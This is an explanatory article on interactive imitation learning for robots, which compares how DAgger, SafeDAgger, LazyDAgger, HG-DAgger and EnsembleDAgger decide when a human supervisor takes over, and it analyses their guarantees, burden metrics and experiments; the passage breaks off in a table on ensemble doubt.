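# Ensemble disagreement and human takeover in interactive robot imitation learning

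## What a gate decides when a robot learns from interventions

In imitation learning, a robot learns a task by copying a supervisor that can already do it, so an engineer doesn't have to write rules for the task or a reward that scores each outcome. The supervisor is often a person with a joystick, keyboard or steering wheel, but in many experiments it is a computer program standing in for a person. What the robot learns is called the robot policy, a function, now usually a neural network, that takes what the robot observes and outputs what it does next. In interactive imitation learning, the supervisor also sometimes takes control while the robot is working, and the robot policy learns from those corrections.

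A gate decides when a human takes over from the robot. One family of methods trains several networks, called an ensemble, for the same task and requests a takeover when the networks propose clearly different actions. In the main alternative, which is older and simpler, a person watches the robot and decides when to step in.

### Why copying demonstrations is not enough

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. The supervisor performs the task repeatedly while a computer records the robot's observations and the supervisor's actions, and a standard supervised-learning algorithm fits the robot policy to those pairs. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe this setup for a car. The observation is an image from a front-facing camera, and the action is a steering angle and a brake signal. Training reduces the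 squared difference between the policy's output and the supervisor's, and nobody corrects the car while it drives.

A robot's actions determine what it observes next. A good driver stays in the lane, so the recordings contain almost no views from the verge. A cloned policy that steers slightly wrong drifts towards the verge, where the images are unlike those in its training data, and it may well steer worse. This mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the robot reaches by itself is called distribution shift.

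For example, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cloned a planning program that played Super Mario Bros. and always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck against the obstacle because no demonstration had started from that position. Recording more demonstrations of the same kind did not help. In a second experiment, with a racing game, the cloned policy did not improve with more training laps because most of the laps were alike.

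Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states the supervisor visits, and the task lasts T steps. If mistakes did not affect later states, the expected number would be Tε. But a single early mistake can leave the robot in unfamiliar states for the rest of the task and lead to up to T more, so the standard worst-case estimate is T²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected number of mistakes is 0.1 in the first case and up to 10 in the second.

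*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss avoids the quadratic growth when the supervisor is deterministic and one policy serves every time step. In that setting, interactive methods have no general advantage without further assumptions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) considers actions that vary smoothly, such as steering angles and joint movements. It proves that the error of a smooth, deterministic cloned policy can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that settles down by itself after a push. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can reduce the problem, as can sufficiently varied demonstrations. If the system is unstable, though, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid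 exponential growth in the worst case. These results for continuous actions are now a better argument than the T² bound for correcting a robot while it acts. Foster and colleagues also think that the practical benefits of interaction are probably real and that current theory is too coarse to explain them.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to handle states that the demonstrations lack. DAgger repeatedly lets the robot policy enter these states and records what the supervisor would do there.

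1. The supervisor demonstrates the task, and the first robot policy trains on the recordings.
2. The robot attempts the task. At each step it executes the supervisor's action with probability β, and otherwise the robot policy's.
3. The supervisor supplies the correct action, the label, for every state the robot visited, whichever action the robot executed there.
4. The new labels join all the earlier data, and the policy trains again on the whole collection.
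5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat with a smaller β. At the end the engineer keeps whichever policy did best on a validation test.

β determines who moves the robot, but the supervisor always supplies the label. The usual schedule starts β at 1, so that the supervisor alone drives in the first round, and then either shrinks it by a constant factor each round or drops it straight to zero. There is some reason to lower β more slowly, because the earliest policies make mistakes that lead to states a better policy will never reach. In the Mario experiment, dropping β straight to zero produced an average distance of 2,980 on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long, and halving it each round produced 3,030. Multiplying it by 0.9 each round made learning markedly slower. After 15 rounds on the racing track, with roughly 1,000 labelled images per round, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off.

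DAgger also guarantees that, after enough rounds, at least one of the policies it has produced has an expected cost no higher than the supervisor's cost, plus u × T × ε, plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy available to the learner, measured over the states visited in all the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the supervisor acts from then on. This bound therefore grows in proportion to the task length T, and no longer with its square, so long as u stays small.

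A good deal hangs on the assumptions:

- The learning algorithm must be "no-regret", meaning that its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy chosen in hindsight. A bounded, strongly convex loss secures this, but training a deep network does not in general satisfy that condition.
- The average of β over the rounds must go to zero.
- Some policy within the learner's reach must imitate the supervisor well across all those states. Otherwise ε is large and the guarantee is worth little.
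- The supervisor must be able to recover from the robot's mistakes within a few steps. Where recovery is impossible, u can be as large as T, and the quadratic growth returns.

The basic theorem also assumes an unlimited number of trial runs in each round, though Ross and colleagues give versions for finite data. It concerns the policy produced at the end of training and does not account for how often the robot crashes before then.

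That omission matters little in a video game but a lot on a real vehicle, because DAgger gives partial or complete control to a policy that has barely begun to learn. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) make this one of their main objections in *HG-DAgger*. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) note in *EnsembleDAgger* that DAgger lets the policy take even a highly unsafe action with probability 1 − β.

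DAgger's other practical problem is labelling. The method needs a label for every state visited in every round, and Zhang and Cho note that this work easily exhausts a human. The resulting labels are also poor. When β is zero, the person turns a steering wheel that has no effect on the car, and people cannot drive well without feeling the result. When β is between zero and one, control switches at random between the person and the robot, which feels to the driver like a car that responds late. Keeping β high would give the human proper control, but at β = 1 the method is behaviour cloning again.

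### The gate and its two decisions

A gate is the rule that determines, at each step, whether the supervisor or the robot policy is in control. Kelly and colleagues call it a gating function, and Menda and colleagues call it a decision rule. DAgger's gate is a weighted coin toss, made regardless of what the robot is doing. Later methods replace the coin toss with a choice that depends on the situation.

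A gate decides when to start an intervention (an unbroken stretch of supervisor control) and when to end it. Different information is available for each decision. While the robot policy is in control, the action the supervisor would take is unknown, unless the supervisor is a program that can answer at every step, so the system has to estimate whether help is needed. During an intervention, the system can measure the discrepancy, which is the distance between the supervisor's action and the action the robot policy proposes in the same state.

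*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) exploits this difference. It also sets a stricter threshold for ending an intervention than for starting one, because with a single threshold, control can switch between human and robot every few steps. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses separate tests for starting and ending an intervention, called Intervene and Cede.

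Starting an intervention late risks a failure, and starting it early takes up a person's time for little reason. Ending it too soon quickly leads to another intervention, while ending it late collects labels for things the robot can already do. The start time also affects what the robot learns. In *HG-DAgger*, a person typically reacts to trouble that has already begun, so the labels demonstrate recovery. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) instead has an operator inspect the motion the policy is about to make and step in before the error. On real manipulation tasks, policies trained on these early corrections made substantially fewer unnecessary recovery movements than policies trained on late ones.

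A gate affects what the robot learns as well as its safety, because in most of these methods the training data gains labels only while the supervisor is in control. DAgger's guarantee relies on a label for every visited state, so it does not carry over automatically. Zhang and Cho argue that their method keeps much of this guarantee if the gate gradually loosens until the robot policy drives all the time, but they kept the threshold fixed in their experiments.

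### Human-gated and robot-gated methods

In a human-gated method the supervisor decides when to take over, while in a robot-gated method the system decides when to request a takeover. A person who knows the task can spot trouble that no formula anticipates, but Hoque and colleagues point out that a human gate requires the supervisor to watch continuously, which becomes impractical when a few people look after many robots. They add that judging when to hand control back can be unintuitive. Kelly and colleagues concede that their human gate does not suit settings where a person cannot quickly recognise danger and react to it.

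A robot gate frees the person to do something else if its warning signal is reliable. If the signal stays low while the robot heads for a failure, the robot sends no request and nobody is watching. The five most often discussed methods differ mainly in that signal.

| Method | Who decides | What starts an intervention | What ends it | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger (2016) | System | A trained classifier predicts a large discrepancy | The same classifier predicts a small one | None |
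| EnsembleDAgger (2018) | System | Doubt or measured discrepancy is too high | Both are low enough | Yes, and it gates |
| HG-DAgger (2018) | Human | The human judges the state unsafe | The human judges it safe again | Yes, but it does not gate |
| LazyDAgger (2021) | System | A trained classifier predicts a large discrepancy | Measured discrepancy falls below a stricter threshold | None |
| ThriftyDAgger (2021) | System | Doubt or risk is too high | Measured discrepancy and risk are both low enough | Yes, and it gates |

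Doubt is how much the actions proposed by the ensemble's members differ in a given state. The networks start from different initial weights or train on different samples of the data, so they tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where there are none. Risk is ThriftyDAgger's estimate of how unlikely the robot is to finish the task from its current state.

SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger each use a single network, trained as a classifier, to predict whether the robot's action would differ much from the supervisor's. Neither has an ensemble, though people often discuss them alongside HG-DAgger as if all three relied on disagreement between networks. HG-DAgger does train an ensemble, but leaves the gate entirely to the human. It logs the ensemble's disagreement whenever the human takes over and uses the log to set a threshold for judging, after training, where the finished policy is likely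 to do badly.

Recent systems still use human gating. *DeMaVLA* (2026), a system for folding clothes, uses a scheme modelled on HG-DAgger to improve a vision-language-action model. Such a model is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motion. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) does the same for a robot hand. When a failure seems imminent, it lets the operator select a point within the last five seconds of motion, presumably because people often notice problems slightly late.

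### Three yardsticks

To compare such methods one has to decide what to count, and the published experiments do not all count the same things.

Success per human label compares the robot's performance with the number of supervisor actions used to train it. The usual performance measure is the autonomous success rate, the share of trials that the trained robot completes with no help available. The label count should include the initial demonstrations as well as the interventions. Without this count, a method that only collects more data can appear to learn faster. Zhang and Cho were early to emphasise the burden on the supervisor, and scored algorithms by the number of queries they made.

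The number of labels is a poor measure of the supervisor's burden, because every change of control takes time too. A person may have to drop other work, walk over to the robot and work out what is going on. In an example that Hoque and colleagues give for LazyDAgger, ten interventions of two actions each and two interventions of ten actions each both yield twenty labels, but the first pattern involves twenty handovers and the second only four. Their burden formula adds the time spent on handovers to the time spent acting. It leaves out the time a person spends watching, which makes human-gated methods look less demanding than they are. The results also call for caution because the supervisor in many of these experiments is a program, such as a rule-based driver for SafeDAgger or a controller trained by reinforcement learning in LazyDAgger's simulated walking tasks. A program does not get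 tired or lose track of what the robot was doing. For robot-gated methods, the timing and frequency of requests also matter. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* that frequent requests raise the operator's workload, while late ones can lead to long stoppages or failures that nobody can repair.

Failures during and after training need separate counts, because the robot and supervisor act as a combined system during training and the robot policy acts alone afterwards. With a gate that never let the robot policy act, the combined system would do as well in training as the supervisor, but the robot would learn nothing beyond behaviour cloning.

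A method can succeed more often than another during training, when a person can intervene, yet produce a policy that succeeds less often on its own. Hoque and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder, giving each method 10,000 steps. All 83 training episodes succeeded with HG-DAgger, compared with 76 of 86 with ThriftyDAgger. When tested afterwards without help, the HG-DAgger policy completed 57 of 100 trials and the ThriftyDAgger policy completed 73. One simulated task is too little evidence to put much weight on the size of that gap. Still, the human operator's help clearly contributed a lot to HG-DAgger's perfect training record. ThriftyDAgger's ten failed training episodes did no harm in a simulator, but on a road such failures could be reason enough to choose HG-DAgger.

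## SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger: predicting where the robot will differ from its supervisor

SafeDAgger (Zhang and Cho, 2016) and LazyDAgger (2021) both start an intervention when a trained classifier predicts that the robot's action would differ greatly from the supervisor's. Neither uses an ensemble, but ensemble methods build on both. EnsembleDAgger adds a doubt test to SafeDAgger's idea of a discrepancy threshold, and ThriftyDAgger borrows LazyDAgger's stricter rule for ending interventions and its way of measuring the supervisor's workload.

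### How SafeDAgger's classifier learns

Write φ(s) for what the robot observes in state s, π for the robot policy and π* for the supervisor. SafeDAgger measures the discrepancy as a squared distance:

ε(s) = ‖π(φ(s)) − π*(φ(s))‖²

The state's label, y, is 0 ("unsafe") if ε(s) is greater than a threshold τ, and 1 ("safe") otherwise. The engineer chooses τ.

These labels record disagreement rather than danger. In their driving experiments, Zhang and Cho compared only steering angles, so a car that steered correctly but failed to brake behind slow traffic would count as safe. Menda and colleagues object that any single value of τ is too strict far from danger and too loose close to it.

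The supervisor's action is missing while the robot drives alone, so the classifier, c, has to estimate y from the observation. Its output is the estimated probability that the state is safe, and training minimises the binary cross-entropy over N recorded states:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ [ y × ln c(φ(s)) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − c(φ(s))) ]

Confident mistakes add the most to the sum. If the classifier gives an unsafe state a 90% chance of being safe, that state adds −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. If the classifier gives it a 10% chance, the state adds only about 0.1.

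The classifier is small. It passes the features from the driving network's last convolutional layer through two more layers. Zhang and Cho expect it to cope with unfamiliar states better than the robot policy does, partly because it trains on a separate set of data and partly because its job is easier. It may only need to tell a crowded road from an empty one. In their sample images, a newly trained classifier seemed to respond mainly to other cars and the start of sharp curves, which fits this explanation. But because the classifier relies on the driving network's features, it will probably miss any detail of the road that the network has not learned to detect.

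In the 2017 version of *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Simulated Driving*, Zhang and Cho also compare the classifier to a value function, which in reinforcement learning estimates the total future reward from a given state. The comparison is loose, because the classifier's label reflects only how a single action compares with the supervisor's, not what happens afterwards.

### The training loop

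SafeDAgger trains the robot policy and the classifier in alternation:

1. The supervisor drives and produces two sets of recordings, D₀ for the robot policy and D_safe for the classifier.
2. The robot policy trains on D₀. The classifier then trains on both sets, with labels that compare this new policy with the supervisor.
3. The car drives. At each step the classifier's output determines whether the robot policy or the supervisor acts.
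4. The system keeps the states that the classifier marked unsafe, with the supervisor's actions as labels, and discards the rest.
5. The robot policy retrains on all the data so far. The classifier then retrains as well, because the policy it has to judge has changed. Steps 3 to 5 repeat.

Step 1 includes separate recordings because a network usually fits its training data closely, so its errors there look smaller than elsewhere. The labels in step 4 need no extra work, since the supervisor is already driving in those states. A human supervisor would also feel the car respond to the wheel, which avoids one of DAgger's problems.

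If the classifier wrongly marks a state safe, the robot policy keeps control and the state is discarded without a label from the supervisor, so nothing in the new data reveals the mistake. A false alarm is much easier to correct because the supervisor takes over, and the system can compare the supervisor's action with the robot policy's and find that they agree.

Daniel Seita, who later co-wrote the LazyDAgger paper, describes a related puzzle in a blog post, *safe dagger* (2020). In step 5 the classifier trains largely on the same data that the robot policy has just trained on. If the policy's training worked, it now agrees with the supervisor on nearly all of those data, so almost every label is "safe". Fair examples of disagreement can then come only from D_safe, which never grows in the published algorithm and contains only states that the supervisor reached. Over several rounds, the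 classifier could learn to classify nearly everything as safe. An engineer could guard against this by reserving part of each round's data for the classifier alone.

### The racing experiment

Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator whose tracks they repainted to resemble multi-lane highways. The supervisor was a rule-based program that read the positions and speeds of nearby cars directly from the simulator. It followed its lane up to the speed limit. When it came up behind a slower car, it moved into a free lane to pass, or braked if no lane was free. The robot policy received only a camera image of 160 by 72 pixels. They used seven tracks for training, each with 40 other cars, and three for testing.

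They set τ at 0.0025, which corresponds to a difference of 0.05 in steering angle, or 2.5% of the full range from −1 to 1. After the initial round of behaviour cloning, 77.7% of the training examples fell below the threshold and the rest counted as unsafe.

SafeDAgger then ran for three rounds and added 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 labelled images. For comparison, Zhang and Cho ran DAgger with the robot policy always driving. They collected up to 390,000 images per round and trained on random samples of the same three sizes. They report that DAgger made up to 39 times as many queries to the supervisor as SafeDAgger, which is the ratio of 390,000 to 10,000 in the last round.

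That ratio overstates how many queries SafeDAgger saves. In this version of DAgger the supervisor never drives after the initial recordings, so its labels are needed only for images that enter the training set. Zhang and Cho could have drawn the random sample first and labelled only those images, and DAgger would then have needed as many queries as SafeDAgger. SafeDAgger still learned faster when both methods had equal numbers of training images, which is better evidence in its favour. This indicates that images from states the classifier marked unsafe are more useful for training than images picked at random. It does not show how DAgger would have done with all 390,000 labels.

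For testing, each policy drove up to three laps on each of the three test tracks, once with traffic and once without. A run ended if the car left the track. Zhang and Cho recorded the number of laps completed, the damage per lap from bumping into other cars, and the squared steering error.

With the gate switched on, even the policy trained only by behaviour cloning drove perfectly. The supervisor was in control 7.11% of the time without traffic and 10.81% with traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the robot policy also drove perfectly without help, and it had improved much faster than the policy trained with DAgger. Behaviour cloning did not produce a good driver even with more demonstrations.

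"Perfectly" here means over at most nine laps in each condition, a short test for a car that Zhang and Cho wanted to drive indefinitely. The weaker policies also averaged between two and three laps out of three in the plots. Seita found the plots hard to read and noted that DAgger was the only other interactive method in the comparison. He would have liked a comparison with SHIV, a 2016 method that also aims to reduce the number of queries.

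The supervisor's share of driving time fell from round to round, but more slowly when the policy had trained with DAgger. Zhang and Cho attribute this to SafeDAgger's concentration on difficult cases. A classifier that had drifted towards labelling everything safe would produce the same decline, so the falling share alone is weak evidence that the policy improved. In this experiment, the policy also drove clean laps without help, which shows that it had improved.

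The simulator ran at 30 steps per second, so 70,000 labels amount to about 39 minutes of driving if the system records every step. If the supervisor drives for roughly a tenth of the time, as in the tests, the car has to drive for more than six hours to collect them. A human supervisor would have to be available throughout, though each spell at the wheel might be very short.

A person also cannot take over within a thirtieth of a second, as the program could. Zhang and Cho therefore ran SafeDAgger again with a classifier that predicted the discrepancy one second ahead. They report a similar trend but give no figures, and they conclude that the method is realistic enough to deploy. That seems optimistic, because a car at 50 miles per hour, roughly the top speed in the simulator, travels about 22 metres in a second, and someone who had been doing other work would probably need more warning.

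### Does a rising threshold preserve DAgger's guarantee?

Zhang and Cho claim that gradually raising τ preserves much of DAgger's guarantee. They argue from the limiting case in which τ exceeds the discrepancy in every state and SafeDAgger becomes DAgger with β, the probability that the supervisor acts, set to zero.

This is correct about who drives, but not about which states receive labels. DAgger's proof requires a label for every visited state, because the loss in each round is an average over all of them. SafeDAgger keeps only the states that the classifier marks unsafe. When τ is greater than every discrepancy, an accurate classifier marks no states unsafe, so the robot policy drives alone and the training set stops growing. To turn SafeDAgger into DAgger, an engineer would also have to keep and label the states marked safe, and SafeDAgger would then no longer need fewer labels than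 DAgger.

Keeping τ fixed, as in the racing experiment, causes a different problem. The supervisor continues to take over, so the data come from states that the combined system visits, but the guarantee is for the robot policy acting alone. Ross and colleagues show that the distance between these two distributions of states is at most 2Tβ, where T is the number of steps in the task. This distance is at most 2 by definition, so the bound is informative only if β is less than 1/T. In a 1,000-step task, the supervisor would have to act less than 0.1% of the time, but it acted 7% to 11% of the time in the racing tests of the first policy. The comparison is rough because the bound assumes a random choice between supervisor and robot at each step, whereas SafeDAgger's gate depends on the state.

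Even a perfect classifier would guarantee only that every action the combined system executed had a squared distance of at most τ from the supervisor's. This is a weaker guarantee than DAgger's theorem provides. Small errors can still accumulate over a long task, so the case for SafeDAgger rests on its experiments rather than on that theorem.

### LazyDAgger's separate rules for starting and stopping

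SafeDAgger can return control to the robot as soon as it predicts that one state is safe, so the supervisor may act for a single step and then have to take over again immediately. Seita had suggested in his post that a person would prefer to act for one unbroken stretch of steps.

LazyDAgger, which Hoque and colleagues built on SafeDAgger, aims for fewer and longer interventions. As in SafeDAgger, an intervention starts when a classifier predicts a discrepancy above a threshold, β_H. It ends when the discrepancy falls below a second threshold, β_R, which is normally lower. Neither threshold is related to the β in DAgger. Engineers call this kind of gap hysteresis. A thermostat uses the same principle when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that the boiler doesn't keep switching on and off around 20.

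For example, suppose the robot starts in control and the discrepancy over the next six steps is 6, 4, 6, 4, 3 and 1, regardless of who is in control.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| One threshold, at 5 | Supervisor | Robot | Supervisor | Robot | Robot | Robot |
| Start above 5, stop below 2 | Supervisor | Supervisor | Supervisor | Supervisor | Supervisor | Robot |

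With separate thresholds instead of one, the number of handovers falls from four to two, but the supervisor takes five actions instead of two.

LazyDAgger also uses the true discrepancy to decide when to end an intervention. The system can measure this discrepancy while the supervisor acts, so the classifier's mistakes affect only the start of an intervention. SafeDAgger uses its classifier to end interventions as well, so a wrong prediction can return control to the robot while its actions still differ from the supervisor's.

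The true discrepancy can also be misleading when a task has several good solutions. Suppose a person could flatten a crumpled cloth equally well by pulling either of two corners. If the robot policy proposes one corner and the person chooses the other, the discrepancy is large, and the person has to keep working even though the robot needed no help.

During the longer interventions, a competent supervisor soon brings the robot back to familiar states, after which the labels add little to the original demonstrations. LazyDAgger therefore adds random noise to the supervisor's actions before the robot executes them. The noise pushes the robot slightly off course, and the supervisor's next actions show how to correct the deviation. This is simple when the supervisor is a program, but a person at the controls would feel the robot respond inaccurately, much as with DAgger's random switching between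 driver and policy. Near an obstacle, the noise could cause a collision.

Later papers do not always distinguish the two methods. *TubeDAgger* (2025), for example, describes SafeDAgger as training on noisy supervisor actions and calls its classifier a "doubt model". Zhang and Cho's algorithm adds no such noise, and their classifier predicts whether the robot will differ from its supervisor, not doubt in the sense of disagreement within an ensemble.

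### Putting a cost on handovers

Counting labels cannot show whether LazyDAgger's longer interventions are worthwhile. Hoque and colleagues therefore define the supervisor's burden, B, as

B = L × C + D

C is the number of handovers in either direction, and D is the number of actions the supervisor performs. L is the latency of one handover, measured in units of the time one supervisor action takes. Handovers take L × C units of time, and the supervisor's actions take D.

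In the earlier example of two ways to collect twenty labels, ten two-action interventions have a total burden of 20L + 20, and two ten-action interventions have a total burden of 4L + 20. If a handover takes as long as one action (L = 1), the totals are 40 and 24. If it takes as long as ten actions (L = 10), they are 220 and 60.

When one method needs fewer handovers but more supervisor actions, the better choice depends on L. LazyDAgger has the lower burden if

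L × C_lazy + D_lazy < L × C_safe + D_safe

As long as LazyDAgger has fewer handovers, this rearranges to

L > (D_lazy − D_safe) / (C_safe − C_lazy)

The right-hand side is the break-even latency, the number of extra supervisor actions LazyDAgger requires for each handover it avoids. In the six-step example above, it is (5 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 1.5, so separate thresholds would save the supervisor time if a handover took longer than 1.5 actions.

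In the ThriftyDAgger paper, Hoque and colleagues write the formula as C × (L + I), where C counts only the switches from robot to supervisor, L covers the handovers in both directions, and I is the number of supervisor actions per intervention. The total is the same as in the LazyDAgger formula, but a latency of 10 in this version corresponds to a latency of 5 in LazyDAgger's.

The burden formula doesn't include failures, so a gate that never requested help would have a burden of zero however often the robot failed. Burden is therefore informative only alongside a success rate. The formula also gives every handover the same weight, although an interruption may be more disruptive if it comes just after the person has returned to other work.

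### Results on simulated walking

Hoque and colleagues compared the two methods on three walking tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. LazyDAgger reduced handovers in all three, by 60% on average, and its policies performed about as well as those from earlier methods.

| Task | Fewer handovers than SafeDAgger | Break-even latency |
|---|---|---|
| Largest reduction | 79% | 0.0 |
| Middle reduction | 56% | 4.3 |
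| Smallest reduction | 46% | 7.6 |

A break-even latency of 0.0 means that LazyDAgger's advantage does not depend on how long handovers take, because it avoided most of them without adding to the supervisor's actions. In the other tasks, the supervisor took 4.3 or 7.6 extra actions for each handover avoided, so LazyDAgger has an advantage only if a handover takes longer than those extra actions.

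A simulated walking robot typically takes an action every few hundredths of a second or faster, so the break-even point of 7.6 actions is less than half a second. No person could put down other work and take control of a robot that quickly. If the supervisor were a person, LazyDAgger would easily score better on this measure.

No person took part in these experiments. The supervisor was a trained controller, which can take over instantly, and a human could hardly control a walking robot's joints step by step anyway. The reader has to supply the value of L. The experiments show that LazyDAgger changes the pattern of interventions as intended, but they do not measure how much human time it saves.

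### The fabric test

Hoque and colleagues also tested both gates on a physical ABB YuMi robot manipulating a piece of fabric, with ten trials for each gate. They did not retrain the robot's policy on the supervisor's corrections, so the trials tested how well each gate requested help during execution. A trial counted as a success if the robot and the supervisor completed the task together.

| | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger |
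|---|---|---|
| Successful trials out of 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Handovers | 53 | 21 |
| Supervisor actions | 34 | 43 |

LazyDAgger required nine more supervisor actions but 32 fewer handovers than SafeDAgger, so its break-even latency is 9/32, or about 0.28, of the time one action takes. SafeDAgger has the lower burden (34 versus 43) if handovers take no time, and LazyDAgger does (64 versus 87) if each handover takes as long as one action.

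The unit of time is much longer here than in the walking tasks, because a single action with fabric means grasping the cloth at one point and pulling it somewhere else, which takes a robot several seconds. Although 0.28 and 7.6 look far apart, the break-even point is therefore a short time in both experiments when measured in seconds.

These totals still make SafeDAgger look better than it was, because they don't penalize its eight failed trials. Per successful trial, SafeDAgger used 17 supervisor actions and 26.5 handovers, while LazyDAgger used about 5.4 actions and 2.6 handovers. By that measure, LazyDAgger put less burden on the supervisor at any latency.

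Each complete intervention involves two handovers, so the counts imply that SafeDAgger's supervisor performed about 1.3 actions per intervention and LazyDAgger's about four. SafeDAgger often returned control after a single pull of the cloth, and its robot policy then had to continue from a state in which it had just needed help.

Hoque and colleagues list equal values of β_R and β_H for LazyDAgger's two fabric tests, one simulated and one physical, so a gap between the thresholds can't explain the longer interventions. These probably came from using the true discrepancy to decide when to stop. The thresholds for starting an intervention may also have contributed. Hoque and colleagues set SafeDAgger's by Zhang and Cho's rule, under which about 20% of the initial data count as unsafe, and a different value might have suited the fabric task better. In their later paper on ThriftyDAgger, they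 acknowledge that both methods require careful tuning.

Ten trials per gate is a small sample. If the gates were equally good, a gap at least as wide as two successes against eight would occur by chance in about 2% of such experiments, by Fisher's exact test. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the size of the advantage remains very uncertain. The trials also used only one robot and one fabric task, so they provide little evidence about other robots or tasks.

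Both of LazyDAgger's failures occurred because the system did not request help when the robot needed it. LazyDAgger takes its method for requesting help from SafeDAgger, using a classifier that has to predict from the observation alone whether the robot will differ from its supervisor. Its better rule for ending interventions applies only once the supervisor is in control, so it could not have prevented either failure.

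## EnsembleDAgger: letting the robot act only where its networks agree

EnsembleDAgger (Menda and colleagues, 2018) lets the robot act only if doubt, the spread of the actions an ensemble proposes, is low and the average proposal is close to the supervisor's action. It does not use a classifier to decide when the supervisor should take over.

### Why networks that fit the same data disagree elsewhere

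A large neural network usually has more weights than it needs to fit its training data, so many different sets of weights fit equally well. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them until the errors on the data are small. Two networks that start from different weights will produce similar outputs on that data, but they may disagree on inputs unlike it.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, derives an exact formula for a simple case, a linear model with more weights than data points. Take a model with two weights whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and suppose that x₂ is zero in every training example. Training finds the right value for w₁. The error never depends on w₂, so w₂ keeps its random starting value. Models with different starting values then agree perfectly on any input where x₂ is zero. If x₂ is 3, their outputs differ by three times the difference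 in their starting values, and the variance of the outputs is 9α², where α² is the variance of the starting weights. In general,

variance of the outputs at x = α² × ‖P x‖²

where P x is the part of the input that no combination of training inputs can reproduce. Real networks aren't linear, and what they learn from the data also affects their outputs far away from it, so this is only a sketch of what happens in them.

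Menda and colleagues use the ensemble's variance as a substitute for the variance of a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that starts with a probability distribution over possible functions and updates it to fit the data. With noiseless data, its variance at x is

k(x, x) − k_N(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k_N(x)

The function k measures how closely the values at two inputs should be related. The first term is the variance without any data. The second is how much the N data points reduce it, where k_N(x) contains the relation of x to each point and K contains the relations among the points. The reduction is large close to the data and small far away, so the variance is a reasonable measure of how unfamiliar an input is. Gaussian processes require a lot of computation for large datasets and inputs such as images, whereas the computation for an ensemble grows only in proportion to the number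 of networks.

In Young's linear case, the ensemble's variance ranks inputs correctly by uncertainty but may get the size of that uncertainty badly wrong. If the true weights come from a normal distribution with variance ρ², the correct variance is ρ²‖P x‖², so the ensemble's variance is off by a factor of (α/ρ)², where α is chosen by the engineer when setting up the training. This error matters little for a gate, because the engineer has to tune the threshold anyway.

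Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, found a more serious problem in simplified networks where only the last layer learns. The ensemble's variance is proportional to that of a Gaussian process if the outputs of the fixed layers follow a Gaussian distribution. With ReLU units, a standard component of neural networks, the two variances differed substantially, and not just by a constant factor. Tuning a threshold cannot correct that, because the ensemble may assign a less familiar input a lower variance than a more familiar one. In their models, the variance measures how much the prediction would change, on average, if the network were infinitely wide.

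### DropoutDAgger, the forerunner

A year before EnsembleDAgger, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017) measured a robot's confidence with a single network in *DropoutDAgger*. Dropout switches off some of a network's units at random, usually only during training. DropoutDAgger also uses dropout while the robot works. It runs each observation through the network N times, with different units switched off each time, to get N proposed actions. If at least a share p of them lie within a distance τ of the supervisor's action, the robot executes their average. Otherwise, the supervisor acts.

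The first DropoutDAgger experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with τ = 0.3, p = 0.6 and a 5% chance of switching off each unit. The robot and supervisor together scored as well as the supervisor alone, and the robot policy learned about as fast as with other versions of DAgger. Adding noise to the robot's observations lowered the combined score under the other versions but not under DropoutDAgger. In a second experiment, a simulated car had to find its way out of a room using noisy distance measurements. DropoutDAgger again kept the combined system safe. A gate based only on discrepancy did too, but the robot policy learned less well with it.

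Menda and colleagues then compared ways of estimating uncertainty on a small curve-fitting problem. They took eight points from the function sin(πx) + 0.2 sin(4πx) and fitted them with a Gaussian process, two kinds of ten-network ensemble and a single network with dropout. Judged by eye, the ensembles resembled the Gaussian process most closely. The simpler ensemble, trained on squared error, needed only 300 passes through the data, while the other two neural methods had 2,400. This is weak evidence for using ensembles on a robot, because the problem had one input and no noise. Menda and colleagues also rescaled all the uncertainty estimates to the same total before comparing them, so the test compared only the shape of the uncertainty, not its size.

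### The two tests

EnsembleDAgger replaces DropoutDAgger's single test with two. Let a₁ to a_M be the actions proposed by M networks, ā their average and a* the supervisor's action. For an action that is a single number, doubt is the variance

σ² = (1/M) × Σ (aₘ − ā)²

and the robot executes ā only if

‖ā − a*‖² ≤ τ  and  σ² ≤ χ

Otherwise the supervisor acts. Menda and colleagues call the first condition the discrepancy rule and the second the doubt rule. The discrepancy rule is SafeDAgger's criterion, except that it uses the true discrepancy instead of the classifier's prediction.

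Suppose five networks each propose a steering angle between −1 and 1, with τ = 0.2 and χ = 0.02.

| Situation | Proposed actions | Supervisor's action | Discrepancy | Doubt | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
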